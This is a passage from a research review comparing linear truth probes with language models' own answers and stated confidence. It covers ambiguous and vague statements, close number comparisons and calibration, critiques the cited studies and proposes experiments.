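| Technical terms | Pseudomonas, a genus of bacteria | 12 |
| Ambiguous referents | Lima, Ohio | 10 |
| Medical claims that need a qualifier | Morphine for colic | 10 |
| Disputed political categories | Dededo, Guam | 6 |

Two of the themes match the cases discussed here, but Dies and colleagues describe this part of the study as exploratory, and it is weak evidence that borderline statements are especially fragile. The counts show how many models had a theme at least once, not what share of their retractions it covered. Dies and colleagues also do not report how often statements of the same type avoided retraction. They instructed Claude to look for ambiguity, technicality and rarity, among other things, so it is less surprising that it found them, although they also told it to report when there was no clear pattern. They do not specify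 whether the retractions came from the probe, the prompts or both.

The counts are also inconsistent. A more detailed breakdown lists rare or archaic words in 19 models, but the broader theme that contains them, rare or obscure concepts, appears in only 15 when it should appear in at least 19.

The violin example shows how hard it is to sort the statements. "A violin is a string" is true if "string" means an orchestral instrument and false if it means a cord, so it is closer to the ambiguous sentence about Lima than to the vague one about the 178-centimetre man. The experiment would be more informative if people first sorted the statements into clear, vague and ambiguous, and the retraction rates of the three groups were then compared.

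### Can a probe detect ambiguity?

A probe could handle ambiguous statements better if the activations distinguished them from clear ones. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on 142 variants of "The man saw the woman with the telescope", where either the man or the woman might have the telescope. "The man saw the woman with the book" has only one sensible reading. Probes on the last noun or the final punctuation mark told ambiguous variants from clear ones with an accuracy of at least 0.9 from the fifth layer on. When Karamolegkou and colleagues asked four models directly about a larger set of such sentences, average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.53.

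The probes may have learned something narrower than ambiguity. Because so many of the sentences are versions of one sentence, a probe could succeed by recognising whether the last noun is something people look through. Probes on the first noun and the verb also reached 0.6 to 0.7, although activations there can't depend on later words. Some of the signal must therefore come from the mix of labels or from differences early in the sentences.

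Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, used a wider range of sentences. They paired ambiguous sentences with clarified versions and took the difference between the two sets' mean activations. Adding this direction to a model's activations made the model more likely to call a sentence ambiguous. The effect was weak, though stronger for sentences that really were ambiguous. Neither study measured whether a truth probe misclassifies ambiguous statements, or which reading its score reflects.

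### Graded series and number gaps

No study appears to plot a truth probe's accuracy against closeness to the boundary for vague predicates. The closest work is *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026), which includes a test of temperatures. People often find two stimuli easier to tell apart if they fall in different categories, such as two speech sounds on either side of the line between "b" and "p". Cacioli looked for a similar effect in six models, using 18 temperatures from −20 to 100 °C. If the models' activations divided temperatures sharply into hot and cold, those on either side of about 22 °C should have been further apart than the difference in degrees would predict, but Cacioli found no such extra separation.

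Activations jumped where numbers gain a digit. The step from 9 to 10 was between 1.4 and 2.3 times as large as the average step between other neighbouring numbers, and the effect at 100 was stronger still. So activations may change gradually along a series for a vague word, as the margin-for-error argument requires, if the series avoids changes in the number of digits. But Cacioli compared activations for the temperatures and did not probe claims such as "20 °C is hot". A model might represent temperature smoothly and still switch abruptly from treating such claims as false to treating them as true.

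For precise statements, the number comparisons by Yuchi and colleagues offer direct evidence. Models answered perfectly when both numbers were in the same notation, even for close pairs such as 570 and 580, but made errors when one number was in scientific notation. Closeness alone therefore did not cause the errors. When the numbers were in different notations and less than 7% apart, the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered at about chance, even with up to five worked examples in the prompt. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version were right on 75% to 85% of such pairs.

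Accuracy near the boundary also depended on what the probes estimated. When each number was estimated separately and the two estimates were compared, accuracy fell once the numbers differed by less than a factor of two. A probe that estimated their ratio directly, from the end of the question, was more accurate at every gap. These probes were trained on 8,000 pairs and used to judge which number was larger, so the results may not carry over exactly to a probe for whether "580 is larger than 5.7 × 10²" is true.

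In some tasks, close pairs are easier to compare than distant ones. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, asked language models to compare familiar items, such as countries by population, and people whose heights the prompt described through a chain of comparisons. As the distance between two items in the ranking grew, accuracy rose for familiar items but fell for the people in the prompt. Fifteen of 18 models showed both patterns. If the prompt states that Leo is taller than Max, the model can read off that comparison, whereas comparing two people at opposite ends of the chain takes several steps of reasoning. A margin of lower accuracy around the boundary is thus most likely where a model relies on stored estimates, as it would for the lengths of rivers.

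Evidence on vaguer categories comes from models' outputs. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), models had to pick the more typical of two members of a category. The best one, Llama-3.1-70B, was almost 20% more accurate when the members differed greatly in typicality than when they differed little. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) had several models label what an automatic checker could verify. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.99 for clear cases but fell sharply for borderline ones, where different models favoured different labels. The paper treats these confident contradictions as a defect rather than appropriate doubt. However, its instructions forbade the models to hedge, so their confident answers are weak evidence that they were certain.

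### The missing experiment

A direct test could use sentences such as "A Dutch man 178 centimetres tall is tall", with heights from 160 to 199 centimetres. Every height has three digits, which avoids the jumps Cacioli found. Naming the nationality matters because the standard for a word like "large" varies with the comparison class, as Égré and Spector point out.

The share of people who accept each sentence would provide the scale. With 30 judges per sentence, a share near 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and with 100 judges the error falls to 5 points. One person's verdict on a borderline case can change from one occasion to the next, so the same people should judge the sentences again some weeks later to separate such changes from disagreement between people.

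Some human judgements of borderline cases are already available. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) digitised ratings from 1978 of how clearly 449 items belong to 18 categories, for example how clearly a bandaid counts as clothing. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) uses 138 scenarios, each already judged "covered" or "not covered" by an average of 30 people. *VAQUUM* (2025) has ratings of how well words like "few" describe pictures with different numbers of objects.

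Researchers could train a probe on clear cases of other vague words, such as "old" and "heavy", and test it on sentences that call people of different heights "tall". They could then refit it with some of the borderline heights included. For each sentence, they would also record the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked, and plot both this probability and the probe's score against the share of people who agree. If the probe's score rose steadily with human agreement while the model's answer jumped from "false" to "true" at a single height, the activations would contain gradations that the answer does not reflect. If both stayed flat while agreement rose from 20% to 80%, the model might not represent those differences, or might represent them in a form that affects neither the probe's score nor the answer.

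A second series, with statements such as "A man 178 centimetres tall is taller than 180 centimetres", would measure errors in handling the numbers. Suppose the probe's score climbs from 0.16 to 0.84 over 2 centimetres in this precise series and over 8 centimetres in the vague one. If both follow the bell curve of the earlier noise model, the standard deviations are 1 and 4 centimetres. Noise in reading heights would then account for about a sixteenth of the variance in the vague series, and most of the borderline zone would come from the word "tall".

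Human agreement would not establish which verdicts are correct. If "tall" has a sharp but unknown cutoff, a man whom only 30% of people call tall might still be tall. The vague series could show how closely probes and answers match human usage, but only the precise series has labels for counting errors.

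## Probes and the model's own answers on the same statements

Linear probes usually classify statements as true or false more accurately than the models themselves do. In the number comparisons by Yuchi and colleagues, for example, the probes averaged 96% accuracy, while the seven models' own answers were right 57% of the time.

The probe may be more accurate than the model's own answers because the activations contain the right answer and the model loses it while producing its output. Another possible explanation is that the probe was trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, whereas the model was given one worked example. If the model loses information while answering, a probe may stay accurate on statements near the boundary between true and false where the model's answers fail. If the probe's advantage comes from training, the same labelled pairs might improve the model's answers just as much.

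### What makes a comparison fair

Probes and the model's own answers should be compared on the same items under the same conditions. Haller and colleagues' slopes don't meet this standard because only P(True) used worked examples. Dies and colleagues' retraction rates don't meet it either.

For a fair comparison, the two methods should also measure the same thing. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models' stated confidence predicted whether they would later commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Similarly, in the paper's own dialogues with Qwen2.5-7B, a probe fitted to the model's first answers tracked whichever answer the model kept.

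Calibration is a third source of unfairness. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that forecasts news events. When the model stated a confidence of 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at 0.75 it was right only 44% of the time. Replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would correct the overconfidence without adding any information about which forecasts are right. Training a probe already makes much of this correction, because it fits the probe's probabilities to labelled outcomes. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the comparison fairer by using the same labelled questions to train linear probes and to recalibrate the model's stated confidence and P(True). The probe still has an advantage, because it can use the labels to set thousands of weights, while recalibration only rescales one number per item.

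Researchers should sort the results by closeness to the boundary, using a measure that depends on neither method, such as the ratio of the two numbers. If they instead select items where the model's answer is near 50%, that answer is bound to do badly, and the probe will look better for that reason alone.

### Disagreements in two older models

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared linear probes on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both small by today's standards, with the models' own answers. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with one right and one wrong answer (SciQ), and true and false claims written by online workers (CREAK). The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column shows the accuracy of a weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities, with weights chosen on 500 separate items. A dash means the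 average did not improve on the probe.

| Dataset and model | Model's answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | – |
| BoolQ, GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ, GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ, GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK, GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | – |
| CREAK, GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe had a large lead only on CREAK, where the models' answers were barely more accurate than chance. On BoolQ both models scored 61.8%, which suggests each gave the same answer to nearly every question. A better threshold might have recovered some accuracy in cases like these.

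Liu, Casper and colleagues found that in most disagreements between the probe and the model's answer, at least one of the two had low confidence. Earlier researchers had likened such disagreements to lying, so the team counted the cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. These were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. They were more common on CREAK, but the probe also made more errors there. On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse.

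They attribute much of the probe's lead to better calibration on uncertain items. Calibration can't fully explain the lead, because lowering a probability from 0.9 to 0.6 doesn't change which answer is favoured, so accuracy stays the same. The probe must also have favoured the right answer more often on items it was unsure about. Those items lie near the probe's boundary, but the study has no independent measure of how close the questions were.

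The paper's best evidence for the training explanation comes from fine-tuning, which means further training of the model itself. After fine-tuning on correct question-answer pairs, GPT2-XL's answers were more accurate than a probe on the original model by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 points on BoolQ. The probe also missed some useful information in the model's answers. On SciQ, GPT-J's answers were less accurate than the probe, but combining the two raised accuracy from the probe's 88.6% to 90.5%.

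### Judging the model's own answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect errors in a model's own answers, using the activations at the words of the answer. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for P(True).

The probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer did about as well as P(True). Using the lowest of these probabilities as a score gave an AUROC of 0.75, which is 0.25 above chance. The probe was 0.35 above chance, so roughly 70% of its advantage over guessing was available from the output alone. Probes also transferred poorly to other datasets, and output probabilities could match most of the performance that did transfer. The probe's additional signal may therefore be largely specific to each dataset.

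Some of that signal was still useful. Orgad and colleagues used the probe to choose among several answers the model gave to the same question, and the probe could pick the right one even when the model didn't give it more often than the others.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) designed a test in which calibration hardly matters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. A method's score on a question was the share of right-wrong pairs in which it ranked the right answer higher. Because both answers in a pair are to the same question, a probe can't succeed by detecting which questions are hard.

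The linear probe beat P(True) and two scores based on answer probabilities in all 12 combinations of three models and four kinds of question. Its relative lead over the best alternative averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. When asked to check the candidates, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" each a 0.98 probability of being correct. The probe ranked both acceptable answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones. But its highest score was 0.465, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate.

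This is the strongest evidence that models lose information when they report their answers, since neither calibration nor the difficulty of the question can explain the probe's lead. However, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions and did not give P(True) the same training. They also phrased each question only one way, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

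### Close pairs of numbers

Yuchi and colleagues grouped the results for both the probes and the models' answers by an independent measure of how close the two numbers were. Their overall figures exaggerate the models' ignorance. Given one worked example, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always chose the second number, whatever the two values were. When they swapped the numbers in the example, Llama-2-7B always chose the first. Its accuracy of about 50% therefore reflects imitation of the example and is weak evidence of how well the model compares numbers.

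Five examples with the correct answer in alternating positions removed this bias in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The smaller models' answers still stayed around chance on close pairs, where four of the seven probes were much more robust. Longer numbers also made the answers worse, but not the probes. Both patterns fit the view that models lose information when they state their answers.

The same experiment supports the training explanation. Fine-tuning the models on the 8,000 pairs used to train the probes raised the average accuracy of their answers from 57% to 92%, closing 88% of the gap to the probes. Llama-3.1-8B's fine-tuned answers were more accurate than its probe (96.4% versus 94.8%). Yuchi and colleagues did not sort the fine-tuned answers by closeness, so it is unclear whether the improvement extends to close pairs.

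They also found that models answered better when probes on their first three layers were more accurate, even though those early probes were weak. The loss may occur because the most accurate representations appeared near the top of the network, too late for the remaining layers to use. Adding the probe's prediction error to the fine-tuning objective, which rewards the model for encoding the comparison clearly, raised the average accuracy of the answers to 95%.

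Probes may offer less improvement over a larger model's own answers. GPT-4.1 answered 94% of the number comparisons correctly without fine-tuning, close to the average accuracy of probes on the smaller models. Its activations are not public, so the researchers could not test whether a probe would have done better.

### Confidence in newer models

On 3,020 forecasts, Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe and the forecasting model's stated confidence had nearly equal AUROCs, 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe was better calibrated. Its expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Recalibrating the stated confidence would probably remove most of this difference, since it ranked forecasts as well as the probe did. The probe multiplied activation values together before weighting them, so it was not strictly linear.

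Probes also ranked forecasts better than stated confidence did on two other models, with AUROCs of 0.768 against 0.669 on GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.783 against 0.691 on GLM-4.5-Air. Some of the probes' input included reasoning in which the model had already written its answer or its probability. After the researchers removed those cases, the probes' lead was 0.110 on GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 on GLM-4.7-Flash, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

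They also tested a model trained to report its confidence. On competition mathematics, a linear probe on the ordinary version of Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best score based on the model's output. After training that rewarded both correct answers and accurate confidence, the probe reached 0.929 and the best output-based score reached 0.865. The probe's AUROC lead had more than halved, and the model's recalibrated stated confidence now had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

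In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), recalibration alone nearly eliminated the linear probe's lead over output-based methods. The paper applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts scores into probabilities, to every method. The best output-based method's Brier score improved from 0.255 to 0.187, compared with 0.184 for the linear probe.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters to state, as their confidence, the scores a linear probe gave their answers. The fine-tuned models stated well-calibrated confidence on factual questions without a probe. But neither they nor the probe detected wrong answers that the model gave consistently. Reading a model's activations instead of its answers may not help if the model firmly represents a falsehood as true.

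All the studies in the table compare the two methods on the same items, but none of them meets every other condition.

| Study | Target | Equal use of labels | Calibration | Sorted by closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Casper and colleagues | The right answer to a question | Only in a fine-tuning check | Unequal | Only by the methods' own confidence |
| Orgad and colleagues | Whether the model's answer is right | No | Does not affect AUROC | No |
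| Gekhman and colleagues | Which answer is right | No | Does not affect rankings | No |
| Yuchi and colleagues | Which number is larger | Only in a fine-tuning check | Unequal | Yes, but not after fine-tuning |
| Sarfati and colleagues | Whether the model's answer is right | Partly, in mathematics | Equal only in mathematics | No |

### Does a model's own state hold anything special?

A probe's lead over the model's own answers would be less interesting if another model's activations gave the same result. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using activations from the end of the question. Some probes used that model's activations and others used a different model's. On full test sets, the other model's activations generally worked about as well.

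Such probes may mostly detect how obscure a question is. When a model's input contained only the names and nouns from each question, probes kept between 54% and 75% of their advantage over guessing on three factual datasets.

Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so Ashuach and colleagues looked separately at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations had an advantage in factual tasks but not in mathematics. The advantage on the factual datasets TriviaQA and HotpotQA averaged between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC across layers, including for Qwen-3-32B, the largest model tested.

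Even with this advantage, the probes did badly. The published differences imply that probes on a model's own activations had AUROCs of roughly 0.48 to 0.58 on these questions, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on the full sets. Choosing the best layer raises the range only to about 0.53 to 0.61.

Ashuach and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the models disagree in boundary regions, where their answers are less certain. But the choice of questions could explain much of the drop. The test kept only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, which takes away the main cue for a probe that detects difficulty. These questions may not be borderline for either model, since one model's training data may mention Tiztoutine many times and the other's may never mention it.

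The selection also puts the probe on the other model at a disadvantage. If that model's activations encode whether it knows the answer, they are a useful signal on most questions but a misleading one on every question in this subset. So the gap is evidence that activations contain some model-specific information about factual questions, but it may overstate how much a model's own activations add.

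Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) studied a similar question about models' answers in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences, then asked the model which was better or whether each was acceptable. Both methods were fairly accurate, but they often gave different results for the same pair. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

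If models had access to their own linguistic knowledge, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. Song and colleagues found no such advantage on 294 pairs on which the models disagreed. They also found none in a second experiment on predicting words or in a separate analysis of the largest models.

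When models with at least 70 billion parameters were asked directly about grammar, their answers were more accurate than judgments based on their sentence probabilities. For smaller models, the probabilities were more accurate. So when a model's answer disagrees with another measure of its knowledge, the answer may be the more accurate of the two. The experiment used output probabilities rather than activations, so it is only indirect evidence about truth probes.

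### What a probe's lead shows

Agolli distinguishes between information that a model contains, information that it uses, and information that it has available for self-assessment. If a probe is more accurate than the model's own answers on new statements, that is evidence that the activations contain information missing from the answers, but not that the model uses it. Showing that the model uses it would require intervening on the activations, as Marks and Tegmark did.

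Agolli cites separate evidence that models use some information about their own reliability. Kumaran and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to its answer predicted whether it would give up that answer when contradicted. The model was very responsive to contrary advice below a certain probability and abruptly became resistant above it. But measuring output probabilities doesn't require a probe, and this signal concerns only whether an answer is correct. Agolli points out that a correct answer can come from bad reasoning, and no study has yet measured a signal for whether the reasoning was sound.

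A probe's lead over the model's own answers is also weak evidence that the information is unavailable for self-assessment, since it may be unavailable only under the prompt tested. The models that always chose the second number might have done better with another prompt, and the models trained on probe scores learned to report information they had previously left out.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a more direct reason to think that reporting loses information. Its linear probes explained 85% of the variation in a model's stated confidence and 55% of the variation in its actual accuracy. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so stated confidence may draw on a different signal from the one that tracks accuracy. As with the probes for different kinds of truth, though, two directions can overlap a good deal even when their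 ordinary cosine is near zero.

Both explanations predict that fine-tuning will improve the model's answers, so its success does not settle the dispute. More labelled examples should help if the answers are worse only because the model had too few. Training should also help if the activations already contain the comparison but the later layers fail to pass it on, because it can change those layers to use the comparison.

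The number of examples needed would help to show whether fine-tuning teaches a model to report information it already has or to make a new comparison. Researchers could fine-tune a model on 50, 500 and 8,000 labelled pairs, train a probe on each of the same sets, and test both on pairs that differ by less than 7%, keeping such close pairs out of the training data. If 50 clear examples were enough to bring the model's answers on close pairs up to the level of the best probe, the model probably had the information already and needed only to learn to report it. If the answers improved only after thousands of examples, fine-tuning might have taught the model a comparison it could not make before. If the probe still did better on close pairs after equal training, that lead would be much better evidence of a loss in reporting than the leads measured so far.
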